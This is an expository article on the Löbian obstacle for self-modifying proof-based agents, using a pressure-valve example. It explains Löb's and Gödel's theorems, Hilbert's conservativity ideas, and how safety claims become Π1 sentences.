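# Conservativity over safety-relevant sentences as a test for trusting a successor agent with stronger axioms

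## Why can a parent agent not simply trust its successor's proofs?

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code, or build another program and hand its work over to it. One line of research in mathematical logic treats such an agent as a prover with a fixed set of axioms, which acts only after proving from them that the action is acceptable. Whether a new version will still behave then becomes a question of which successors the agent can prove acceptable. By the obvious route, the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, let alone one that reasons from stronger axioms. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem underlies it. Conservativity over safety-relevant sentences is a test that might reduce the obstacle. A successor passes if it proves no safety claim that the first agent could not already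 prove, though it may prove new things about any other subject.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The model comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The parent is the agent that decides whether to build another, and the successor is the agent it would build. The parent reasons from a theory T and the successor from a theory S. A theory consists of the rules of logic and a set of axioms, where a computer can check whether any given sentence is an axiom.

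The parent may take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action meets its goal. (In the original version, the proof must show that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance.) Building a successor is an action, so the same rule applies.

Suppose the parent controls a valve on a pressure vessel. A fixed program computes the pressure in the vessel for each valve setting a and time step t. Let Safe(a) be the claim that the computed pressure under setting a stays at or below 100 at every time step. The parent chooses a setting only after proving Safe(a) in T. Safe(a) is a claim about the program's output, and so ultimately about numbers. No proof in T settles whether the program describes the real vessel correctly.

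Now the parent considers handing the valve to a successor that follows the same rule with S in place of T. From the successor's source code, the parent can prove that the successor never moves the valve without a proof in S that the new setting is safe. But the parent cannot list in advance the settings that the successor will choose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work on this model. Its *New report*, which announced a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why: an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. The parent therefore has to reason about all of the successor's possible actions at once, from a general property of how the successor chooses them.

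The same announcement acknowledges that nobody expects a real machine to run on formal proofs alone, but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, add that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment but a natural one for reasoning about source code, where a self-improving system would want very high confidence.

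### Proofs as numbers

The parent needs sentences about proofs to reason about its successor's proofs, but T contains only sentences about numbers. The parent can therefore use Kurt Gödel's coding, which assigns a number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. Because a computer can check whether a sequence is a correct proof, "n codes a proof of φ in T" is an arithmetical property of n. Prov_T(φ) is the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Con(T) expresses the consistency of T with the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

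These two sentences have different logical forms, and almost everything later depends on the difference. A Σ1 ("sigma-one") sentence, such as Prov_T(φ), claims that some number has a property that a computation can decide. If the sentence is true, a long enough search will find such a number and confirm it. A Π1 ("pi-one") sentence, such as Con(T), claims that every number has a property that a computation can decide. Safe(a) is also Π1, with time steps as the numbers. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking finitely many numbers cannot confirm it. Fallenstein and Soares use a larger-scale example of the same form, in which the property to check for each ℓ is that "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world".

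A theory that contains basic arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence. For example, if the pressure passes 100 at step 4,812 after some action a, each stage of the program's run up to that step can be written as a line of arithmetic about particular numbers. The basic axioms for addition and multiplication settle every such line. The last line gives the pressure at step 4,812, say 103, and logic then yields "there is a step at which the pressure exceeds 100". So T proves that a is unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that such refutations are available even in Robinson arithmetic, which has seven simple axioms and no induction. If a is safe, however, T may or may not prove it, and Gödel's first theorem supplies true Π1 sentences that a given consistent theory does not prove.

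The theory can also prove this fact about itself. The recipe that turns a successful run into a proof is a program like any other, and a theory with enough induction can verify that the recipe always works. Peano arithmetic, which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction for every formula, is more than strong enough. Hence for every Σ1 sentence φ, T proves

φ → Prov_T(φ).

Logicians call this provable Σ1-completeness. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) lists it among the conditions that the standard provability predicate satisfies. It says that truth implies provability, but only for Σ1 sentences. The parent will need the converse, that provability implies truth, for Π1 sentences like Safe(a).

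Prov_T(φ) is itself a Σ1 sentence, whatever φ is, so it can take the place of φ above. T therefore proves Prov_T(φ) → Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)), which means that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) describes this argument as the usual way to derive the third of the conditions from which Löb's theorem follows.

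### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory T containing elementary arithmetic does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. An agent that has only T therefore cannot prove T's consistency. The theorem gives no reason to doubt T, and it may still be possible to establish T's consistency by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did so for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic does not prove.

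Consistency is in any case less than the parent would like. It would like proofs to be reliable, in the sense that whatever has a proof is true. T has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences (a theorem of Alfred Tarski), so one cannot write this down as a single claim. One writes it as a scheme instead, the reflection principle, with one instance for each sentence φ:

Prov_T(φ) → φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance Prov_T(φ) → φ if and only if T proves φ. So if T cannot prove a sentence, it also cannot prove that the sentence would be true if T proved it. The theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Löb's theorem implies that all such sentences are provable.

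The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the short proof in full. It uses three facts about provability. First, if T proves φ, then T proves that φ is provable. Second, T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. Third, T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable, which is the consequence of Σ1-completeness above. The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, which says that for any property C that arithmetic can express, one can construct a sentence B such that T proves "B if and only if B has property C".

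In this argument, "provable" means provable in T throughout. Suppose that, for some setting a, T proves the reflection instance "if Safe(a) is provable, then Safe(a)". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B that T proves equivalent to "if B is provable, then Safe(a)".

1. T proves: if B, then, if B is provable, Safe(a). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. T proves that the statement in line 1 is provable, by the first fact.
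3. T proves: if B is provable, then the sentence "if B is provable, then Safe(a)" is provable. This comes from line 2 by the second fact.
4. T proves: if B is provable, and "B is provable" is provable as well, then Safe(a) is provable. This is the second fact again, applied to line 3.
5. T proves: if B is provable, then "B is provable" is provable. This is the third fact.
6. T proves: if B is provable, then Safe(a) is provable. Lines 4 and 5 give this together.
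7. T proves: if B is provable, then Safe(a). Here, and only here, the proof uses the assumption about reflection.
8. T proves B, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence.
9. T proves that B is provable, by the first fact.
10. T proves Safe(a), from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses no facts about valves or pressures, so it works for every sentence, including false ones. If we replace Safe(a) with 0 = 1, the assumption becomes that T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which amounts to T proving Con(T), and the conclusion becomes that T proves 0 = 1. So a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second theorem.

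Löb's result depends partly on how provability is coded. The logician J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability under which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. In a consistent theory, this variant picks out the same theorems as the ordinary notion, yet Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. By Löb's argument, the variant must therefore violate the second or the third fact. The parent needs both facts to work out which statements a successor can derive from which others, so Rosser's variant is of little use to it.

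The theorem does not prevent the parent from trusting a proof it can read. For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of Safe(a), then Safe(a)". If n does code such a proof, T proves Safe(a) by that proof. If it does not, T proves that it does not by running the checker. But T lacks the step from these separate statements to the general one, "if some n codes a proof of Safe(a), then Safe(a)". A parent that receives a finished proof in T can therefore check it and act on it. Fallenstein and Soares build their agent this way. A suggester, which the agent need not trust, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. A verifier checks the proof, and if the proof is bad, the agent takes the default action. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the agent has to approve, in advance, a new verifier whose proofs it will never see.

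### How the obstacle arises

For the valve, the parent's reasoning would have to go as follows. From the source code it proves in T that if the successor takes action a, then Prov_S(Safe(a)). Its action rule demands something else, namely a proof in T that if the successor takes action a, then Safe(a). To get from the first to the second it needs, for each setting a,

Prov_S(Safe(a)) → Safe(a),

which is the reflection principle for S, restricted to safety claims. Everything else is bookkeeping. Fallenstein and Soares carry out the bookkeeping for their own agent, where the claim at issue is that the new action is at least as good as the new default. By inspecting the new code, the parent can prove that the successor will either take an action for which S proves this claim, or take the default itself. Given reflection for S, the new action is at least as good in both cases. If the new default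 is also at least as good as the old one, the parent can approve the rewrite. This is the argument by which a human designer would justify the architecture in the first place, and the designer gets away with it because she believes that what S proves is true.

Suppose S is the same theory as T. By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection instance for Safe(a) only if it already proves Safe(a). The parent can therefore have the instance for every setting only if it already proves every setting safe, in which case the vessel needs no controller. If some setting is in fact dangerous, T proves that it is dangerous, because T proves every true Σ1 sentence. If T also had the reflection instance for that setting, it would prove the setting safe as well, and so be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares reach the same absurdity in their own framework, where T would have to prove that every possible action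 is at least as good as the new default, making the default the worst possible policy.

Checking each setting separately does not let the parent avoid reflection. Suppose there are only two settings, a trickle that T proves safe and a wide-open valve that T proves unsafe. The parent then only has to show that its successor will never open the valve wide. But the successor will do so if it finds a proof that this is safe, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. To prove that no such proof exists, T would have to prove its own consistency. So the parent cannot rule out, from the action rule alone, that a successor that also uses T will open the valve wide. This is an inference from Gödel's theorem. A parent that could trace the successor's whole search might do better, but it would have to predict the successor in detail.

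Giving the parent the missing axiom, the reflection principle for its own theory, does not work. A theory that extends ordinary set theory and includes this principle for itself can be constructed, but by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe how the inconsistency would affect an agent's behavior, and they call the result the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed at some time, no matter when. It reasons that if it does not press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that reasons from standard set theory cannot complete the argument because it lacks the reflection principle, and so it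 presses the button. The lack of reflection therefore prevents the paradox, and a remedy that gave the parent more trust in its successor could bring it back.

Suppose S is stronger than T, with all of T's axioms and some more. This case matters because new axioms are one way for an agent to prove more than it could before. Every proof in T is also a proof in S, and T can prove that Prov_T(φ) → Prov_S(φ). If T also proved Prov_S(φ) → φ, it would prove Prov_T(φ) → φ, and by Löb's theorem it would already prove φ. Arbital's explanatory page *Löbstacle* describes the obstacle in terms of consistency. Before the parent adds axioms, it should prove that the enlarged set is consistent. But the consistency of S implies the consistency of T, so the parent would have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

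For claims like Safe(a), these two versions are nearly equivalent. Suppose that S proves Safe(a) but Safe(a) is false. Then T proves the negation of Safe(a), because T proves every true Σ1 sentence. S contains T, so it proves the negation too and is inconsistent. The parent can carry out this argument in T, so a proof of Con(S) in T would give it all the reflection it needs for the valve. But as long as S contains T, the parent cannot prove Con(S) in T, so it has no proof in T that S is reliable. This holds even if the new axioms are true and the designers have excellent reasons to believe them.

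### Weaker successors

The proof does go through when S is weaker than T. Fallenstein and Soares describe a construction from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the reflection principle for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the reflection principle for T1, and so on. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a certain very large infinite set) is consistent. A parent that reasons from T7 has the reflection principle for T6 among its axioms, so it can approve a successor that reasons from T6. That successor can approve one that reasons from T5. After seven rewrites, the successor reasons from T0 and cannot justify another rewrite by this argument.

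Starting from a stronger theory delays the problem but does not remove it. The first parent could reason from the union of T0, T1, T2 and so on, which comes after all the finite stages. But its successor must then reason from some particular Tn, which leaves only n more steps. Any higher starting point also allows only finitely many steps, because the ordinals, the numbers that index such extended sequences, contain no infinite descending chain.

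The line of successors also loses the ability to prove some theorems as its theories get weaker. Goodstein's theorem is a plain statement about whole numbers: certain sequences, which may at first grow enormously, all eventually reach 0. Peano arithmetic proves this for each starting number separately, but not for all of them together. A theory that adds the reflection principle for Peano arithmetic, in the form that covers all numbers at once, does prove the general statement. An agent that steps down from this stronger theory to Peano arithmetic gives up the theorem only to have a successor it can approve, which is odd for a procedure meant to produce self-improvement.

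The problem extends beyond this model. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once its internal proof search has shown that the rewrite raises expected utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a "proof-carrying gate" on self-modification. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it faces the same obstacle when it considers a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory. They also argue that the machine must prove a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is, and that it cannot do so because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine might approve any policy, including the best one.

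### Less than full trust

One response is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do not want to modify themselves. In one of their results, however, the agent's trust in itself depends on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Fallenstein and Soares had already warned that one system that replaces proofs with probabilities runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

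*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, and asks only for approximate trust over a bounded horizon. This slightly overstates the theorem. The obstacle applies to successors at least as strong as the parent, whereas T7 can fully certify the weaker T6. Fallenstein and Soares also point to infinite sequences of theories in which each theory proves the next one sound for a restricted class of sentences, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered widening the action rule.

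The parent could ask for less in another way, without giving up the proofs or the stronger axioms. It does not need to vouch for most of what a successor with more mathematics will prove, because most of it has no bearing on the valve. Considering only safety claims is not enough by itself, since the ten-line proof above needed reflection for a single safety claim. The parent would also have to change what it asks about those claims. Instead of a proof that the successor's safety theorems are true, it might need only a proof that S proves no safety claim that T does not already prove.

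## What does the conservativity test require, and where does it come from?

To state that condition exactly, the designers must first choose the class Γ (gamma) of sentences that count as relevant to safety and action. For the valve, Γ might contain only the sentences Safe(a), one for each setting, or it might contain every Π1 sentence. S is Γ-conservative over T if T also proves every sentence of Γ that S proves. Blanck (2021) gives this standard definition in *Hierarchical Incompleteness Results for Arithmetically Definable Extensions of Fragments of Arithmetic*. Blanck does not propose using it to decide whether a parent should build a successor. That application is an inference from the logic.

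As a single arithmetical sentence, the test is

for every φ in Γ, Prov_S(φ) → Prov_T(φ).

The test differs from the reflection principle, Prov_S(φ) → φ, which Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving. Under reflection, the existence of a proof implies a fact about the valve, whereas under the test, a proof in one theory implies only that a proof exists in the other. The test is therefore a claim about two theories and does not determine whether any valve setting is safe.

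The test does not limit how S differs from T outside Γ. S may have axioms about infinite sets of any size, and it may contradict T or prove falsehoods. For example, one of Blanck's corollaries implies that T plus the axiom "T is inconsistent" proves no Π1 sentence that T does not already prove, although that axiom is false whenever T is consistent. Within Γ, S may prove only sentences that T also proves, but it need not prove all of them. If S contains T, the two theories prove the same sentences of Γ.

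However, the test applies to everything S proves, not just to its axioms. An axiom outside Γ can have consequences in Γ. For example, Goodstein's theorem is not a Π1 sentence, but adding it to Peano arithmetic lets us prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which is a Π1 sentence.

### Hilbert's real and ideal statements

The idea behind the test goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s was defending classical mathematics against critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer. Contradictions had turned up in set theory, and Brouwer rejected the principle that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it. Hilbert wanted to keep all of this mathematics. He proposed to treat it as a tool and to show, by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that using it could never lead to a false elementary statement.

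Hilbert (1926), in *On the infinite*, sorts the formulas of mathematics into two kinds. Some, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, communicate a fact that anyone can check by counting strokes. The others have no such content, and Hilbert called them ideal, after the ideal elements that mathematicians already used. Geometers add points at infinity so that any two lines in a plane meet, and algebraists add the square root of −1 to simplify theorems about the roots of equations. Hilbert needed ideal statements to keep the ordinary laws of logic. The claim that a + 1 = 1 + a for every a can be checked for each particular a, but its negation is that there is a counterexample among infinitely many numbers, and nobody can try them all.

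A year later, in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Hilbert (1927) called the checkable formulas real propositions. He compared them to the consequences of a physical theory that an experiment can test, since physicists do not test every line of a derivation either. Both papers set one condition for using ideal elements, which is a proof of consistency. Hilbert explains that adding them must cause no contradiction "in the old, narrower domain", and that any relations this yields between the old objects must already hold there.

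Hilbert argued that the tools are useful even if they yield nothing new about the old objects, because they make proofs shorter and easier to find. A successor that passes the test could be useful for the same reason (again an inference), since it might prove in a few pages a safety theorem that the parent could prove only at enormous length.

Scholars disagree about whether Hilbert aimed for conservativity. *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) describes his programme as a specific method for interpreting proofs, meant to show that every meaningful statement with a dubious proof also has one that avoids the dubious statements. Zach (2018), in *Hilbert's 'Verunglückter Beweis', the first epsilon theorem, and consistency proofs*, points out that Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays almost always spoke of consistency. Zach found only two passages where Hilbert comes close to claiming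 conservativity. One is the condition on ideal elements. In the other, from 1923, Hilbert says only that a finite theorem can "presumably" always be proved without infinite methods. Zach also argues that Hilbert's real propositions contained no variables at all. Later commentators, including Georg Kreisel and Craig Smoryński, took the programme to aim at conservativity for general statements, which amounts to conservativity for Π1 sentences.

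Zach's textual evidence is strong, and the distinction matters for the test. If S is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, it is already conservative over T for statements without variables. Basic arithmetic settles each of these by calculation, so S proves only the true ones, and T proves those too. For Π1 sentences, conservativity can fail even when both theories are consistent. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true Π1 sentence that T does not prove, and a stronger S may well prove it. This theorem alone is a serious objection to Hilbert's programme if he aimed for Π1-conservativity, but if he aimed for a consistency proof, the objection has to come from the second theorem.

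### Removing an ideal element from a proof

Hilbert's preferred method shows what it takes to establish conservativity directly. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains it for a simple case, which carries over to the valve. Let A(x) be the statement "under setting a, the pressure exceeds 100 at step x". The ideal element is a term ε that stands for some step at which the pressure exceeds 100, if there is one, and for an arbitrary number otherwise. With this term, "the pressure exceeds 100 at some step" becomes simply A(ε), with no need for the words "at some step". The main axioms governing ε have the form

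A(t) → A(ε),

where t may be any term for a number.

Suppose a proof of some real statement F uses this one ideal term and the axiom A(5000) → A(ε), and F itself does not contain ε. We first replace ε with 0 throughout the proof. The axiom becomes "if the pressure exceeds 100 at step 5,000, then it exceeds 100 at step 0". This is a statement about two particular numbers, so we can calculate whether it is true. If it is, the proof now derives F without ideal elements, from true statements that a calculation can confirm.

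If the statement is false, then the pressure exceeds 100 at step 5,000 but not at step 0. Running the program from step 1 must therefore reach a first step at which the pressure exceeds 100, say step 4,812, and we replace ε with 4812 throughout the original proof. The axiom becomes A(5000) → A(4812), which is true because A(4812) is true. We need the first such step because Hilbert's system expresses mathematical induction by an axiom that makes ε the smallest number with the property. Whether the statement is true or false, the result is a proof of F in the real part of the system. Zach calls this "something stronger than consistency", namely conservativity of the ideal system over the real one. Consistency follows as a special case, since an ideal proof of a false equation would turn into a real proof of it.

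With several ideal terms, the procedure is much harder to control because one term can occur inside another, so a substitution that repairs one axiom may falsify another that was true before. The method then needs repeated rounds of corrections, and someone has to prove that they end. Zach recounts in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert's, published a proof in the 1920s that turned out to be wrong. Ackermann gave a correct one for arithmetic in 1940, but it used a form of induction, along a sequence extending beyond the whole numbers, that Peano arithmetic does not prove. Zach writes in the 2026 paper that the infinite thus comes back "through a back door".

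A parent that wanted to approve a successor this way would need the same two things: a procedure that turns every proof in S of a sentence in Γ into a proof of that sentence in T, and a proof in T that the procedure always finishes.

### From consistency to conservativity

Hilbert also had a shorter argument, which ignores the inner workings of proofs and needs only the consistency of S. In the 1927 lecture, he illustrates it with Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ when p is greater than 2. Suppose somebody proves the theorem with ideal methods, but particular numbers violate it. Calculating both sides of the equation for those numbers proves that they are equal, while substituting the numbers into the theorem proves that they are not, so S would be inconsistent. Anyone with an elementary proof that S is consistent would therefore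 also have an elementary proof of Fermat's theorem.

The same reasoning lay behind the earlier point that a proof of Con(S) in T would give the parent all the reflection it needs for the valve. It also yields conservativity, for any Π1 sentence. Let S contain basic arithmetic, and suppose that T proves Con(S) and that S proves Safe(a). Then T proves Safe(a) as well:

1. T proves "S proves Safe(a)". This is a true Σ1 sentence, and T proves all of those.
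2. T proves "if Safe(a) is false, then S proves that it is false", by provable Σ1-completeness, which holds for S because S contains basic arithmetic.
3. T therefore proves "if Safe(a) is false, then S is inconsistent".
4. T proves Con(S), so it proves Safe(a).

The argument holds however S proved Safe(a), even if S used infinite sets or axioms that the parent cannot assess, but it does depend on the form of the sentence. Suppose S instead proves "a relief valve opens at some step", which is Σ1. If this is false, the valve stays shut at every step, and there may be no finite calculation in S that reveals the error, so the argument has no equivalent of line 2.

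The parent can carry out the same argument inside T for all Π1 sentences at once. So if T proves Con(S), it also proves the whole test, "for every Π1 sentence φ, Prov_S(φ) → Prov_T(φ)". This second proof would be the parent's certificate that S is conservative.

According to Zach, Hilbert presented this result as a surprising application of proof theory several years after he and his students had settled on their strategies for proving consistency. Bernays later drew a similar conclusion from the proof transformations. Given an ideal proof of a general statement, one substitutes a particular number and transforms the resulting proof into a calculation that verifies the statement for that number.

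### Why Gödel's theorem blocks this route

A theory is Γ-sound if every sentence of Γ that it proves is true. For theories that contain basic arithmetic, Π1-soundness and consistency are equivalent. A consistent theory is Π1-sound by Hilbert's argument. Conversely, an inconsistent theory is not Π1-sound, because it proves the false Π1 sentence 0 = 1. Blanck lists two general facts that together imply this equivalence and extend part of it to more complicated classes of sentences.

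T can also express Π1-soundness in a single sentence. This is possible because a formula can define truth for Π1 sentences, although Tarski's theorem rules out one that does so for all sentences of T. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) uses such restricted truth formulas to write Γ-soundness as "for every φ in Γ, if φ is provable, then φ is true". The paper then restates Gödel's second theorem as the claim that no sufficiently strong Π1-sound theory with a computable list of axioms proves its own Π1-soundness.

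T cannot prove Con(S) when S is consistent and contains T, so a parent reasoning in T cannot rely on a consistency proof to justify trusting a successor with stronger axioms. Hilbert's programme ran into the same difficulty. It was meant to prove, by elementary methods, the consistency of a system that, as far as anyone could tell, already contained those methods. In 1931 Gödel left open whether some elementary methods might lie outside the system, and Bernays agreed that the question was unsettled. Methods outside T would not help the parent, because its action rule allows it to act only on proofs in T.

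But Gödel's theorem does not rule out conservativity itself, or even a proof of it in T. Suppose that T proves the test for Π1 sentences. Applied to the sentence 0 = 1, the test states that if S proves 0 = 1, then so does T. What the parent obtains is therefore

Con(T) → Con(S),

a relative claim that T can prove without proving either side. The method of transforming proofs delivers exactly this kind of result. It turns a contradiction in S into a contradiction in T, and it needs no assumption that T is free of contradictions.

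### Consistency, soundness and conservativity compared

Consistency is a property of S alone, whereas Γ-soundness relates S to the facts and Γ-conservativity relates S to T. When Γ contains only Π1 sentences, consistency and Γ-soundness coincide, so the three properties are easy to confuse. But a consistent theory can fail to be Γ-sound when Γ also includes Σ1 sentences, which claim that something eventually happens. For example, if T is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem, so is T plus the axiom "T is inconsistent". This enlarged theory proves the false Σ1 sentence that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in T, so it is not Σ1-sound.

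A theory can also be sound without being conservative. Suppose that everything T proves is true, and let S be T plus the axiom Con(T). Then everything S proves is also true. But S proves Con(T), a Π1 sentence that T does not prove, so S fails the test for Π1 sentences. The test rejects this successor even though it would never have made a false safety claim, because S fails if it proves any Π1 sentence that T does not, whether or not that sentence is true.

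Conservativity without soundness is the more worrying combination. Suppose Γ includes the claim that a relief valve eventually opens, and the designers have mistakenly made this an axiom of T. A successor that uses the same theory passes the test despite the false axiom. A mistaken axiom about safety itself has worse effects. If the designers add Safe(a) to T for a setting a that is in fact dangerous, T also proves that the setting is dangerous, so T becomes inconsistent. It then proves every sentence, so every successor passes, including one that proves the wide-open valve safe.

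What conservativity does is pass on whatever soundness T already has. If S proves a sentence φ of Γ and S is Γ-conservative, then T proves φ, and if T is Γ-sound, φ is true:

Prov_S(φ) → Prov_T(φ) → φ.

The test supplies the first arrow. The second is reflection for T restricted to Γ, which says that if T proves a sentence in Γ, that sentence is true. Human designers may accept this because they have their own grounds for trusting T, and they can then trust the safety theorems of S to the same degree. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove reflection only for sentences that T already proves.

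A closely related test in work on self-modifying agents requires soundness instead of conservativity. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes such a sequence, from joint work with Paul Christiano, and uses what is in effect Hilbert's argument to show that each theory also proves the next Π1-sound. This is enough for an agent to approve its successor when the goal is a Π1 sentence, such as the note's example, "do not destroy the world". The parent can conclude that the successor's safety theorems are true, but each successor has a weaker theory than its parent. Such a successor is conservative for any choice of Γ, because its parent already proves everything that it proves.

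## Which safety and action claims are Π1 sentences?

Fallenstein turns the goal "do not destroy the world" into a sentence about numbers by assuming that the world is computable and that a formula can express "the world is not destroyed before time t". Only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t, so for each t a finite calculation can determine whether the formula holds. The goal then becomes the claim that the formula holds for every t, which is a Π1 sentence. Safe(a) has the same structure, with the pressure program in place of the world.

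The calculation does not have to be practical. Simulating a world up to time t might take far longer than the world takes to reach t. The form of the sentence depends only on whether such a calculation exists, and the parent can reason about a program without running it.

### Adding the action

Before it acts, the successor in this model proves b → G, where b describes an action and G is the goal. The parent does not know which action the successor will choose, so it should talk about the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, a rule given in Arbital's *Vingean reflection*. The parent therefore needs the general claim that, for every action b, if S proves b → G, then b → G. This requires every sentence b → G to belong to Γ. Fallenstein ensures that these sentences are all Π1 by requiring b to be a Δ0 ("delta-zero") formula. The quantifiers in such a formula run only up to stated bounds,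 so a finite search can decide whether it is true.

For the valve, let b be "the controller sets the valve to a at step 40", and let G be "at every step t, the pressure is at or below 100". Since b does not mention t, we can move it inside the quantifier. The sentence

b → (for every t, the pressure at step t is at or below 100)

is equivalent to

for every t, (b → the pressure at step t is at or below 100).

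For each t, a computation can decide the part in brackets by running the controller to step 40 and the vessel to step t, so the whole sentence is Π1. A single step at which the pressure exceeds 100 would refute it, provided the controller chose a at step 40 in that run.

Without the condition on b, b → G is in general not Π1. Suppose b is "the controller keeps the valve at a forever". A pressure of 103 at step 4,812 no longer refutes b → G, because the controller might move the valve at a later step and make b false. No finite run can rule this out. The designers can instead claim that, at every step t, if the valve has stayed at a up to step t, then the pressure at step t is at or below 100. This stronger claim is Π1 and implies the original.

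Fallenstein's condition is stricter than necessary, however, because a Σ1 action description causes no problem. If b is "the controller sets the valve to a at some step", a counterexample consists of a step at which the controller sets the valve to a and a step at which the pressure exceeds 100, and a single number can code both steps.

### Safety and liveness in program verification

Computer scientists who prove programs correct make a similar distinction. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separates safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. His first example is a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out, and the number of messages must never fall below zero or exceed the capacity. Lamport proves this with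 an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves.

An invariant also lets T prove a Π1 sentence without checking infinitely many cases. Suppose that under setting a the pressure starts at 60 and the program computes each new pressure as half the old one plus 45. If the old pressure is at most 100, the new one is at most 95, so one use of induction proves Safe(a). Often the safety claim alone is too weak an induction hypothesis. In Lamport's example, the processes read two counters rather than the number of messages, so he attaches to each point in the program a statement that links the counters to that number.

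Liveness needs a different kind of argument, which Manna and Pnueli (1990) describe in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* as induction on a quantity that measures how far the program is from the good event. If a shutdown routine has twelve tasks left and completes one at each step, it must finish, because the number of remaining tasks cannot fall forever.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised the distinction by modelling an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "the pressure never exceeds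 100 before the vessel is empty, and the vessel eventually becomes empty", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

This definition of safety does not guarantee a Π1 sentence, because it requires every violation to have a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, but does not require that a computation can recognise that beginning. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, add this condition. They study monitors that watch an untrusted program and intervene when its next step would violate a policy. If a computation can decide whether each finite beginning of an execution is acceptable, the resulting policies are exactly the Π1 properties of programs. The paper credits this result to Viswanathan and proves it again for its own model.

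One half of the proof describes a search through every finite beginning of every execution of the program. The search stops if it finds an unacceptable beginning and otherwise runs forever, so a finite calculation exposes any violation. For the other half, we start from a search that stops exactly when the program violates the policy, and we call a sequence of n events unacceptable if that search stops within n steps.

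Hamlen and colleagues also show why the computability condition is needed. In their model, the first event of each execution encodes the program's code. A detector that did not have to be computable could use that code to determine at once whether the program will ever halt. The liveness property "the program eventually halts" would then meet all the other conditions for a policy that a monitor can enforce.

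Their result covers programs that read inputs, which matters for the valve. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* describes the environment of a tiling agent as fully known, deterministic and closed, but the controller may read a sensor whose values nobody can predict. "For every finite sequence of readings, the pressure stays at or below 100 while the controller processes them" is still a Π1 sentence, because one number can code a finite sequence. But it covers even the worst possible readings, so it may be false even if the actual run would be safe. The designers may have to restrict which readings the claim covers, for example by claiming only that the pressure at step t is acceptable if all readings up to step t lie in a certain range.

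Researchers in program verification have also begun to consider programs that modify themselves. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every self-modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing.

### Comparing expected utilities

Some goals are a matter of degree. The agent of Fallenstein and Soares may take a new action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default action. In the basic version of their model, expected utility only has to be definable in the language of set theory, so it may not be computable, and the comparison is not guaranteed to be Π1.

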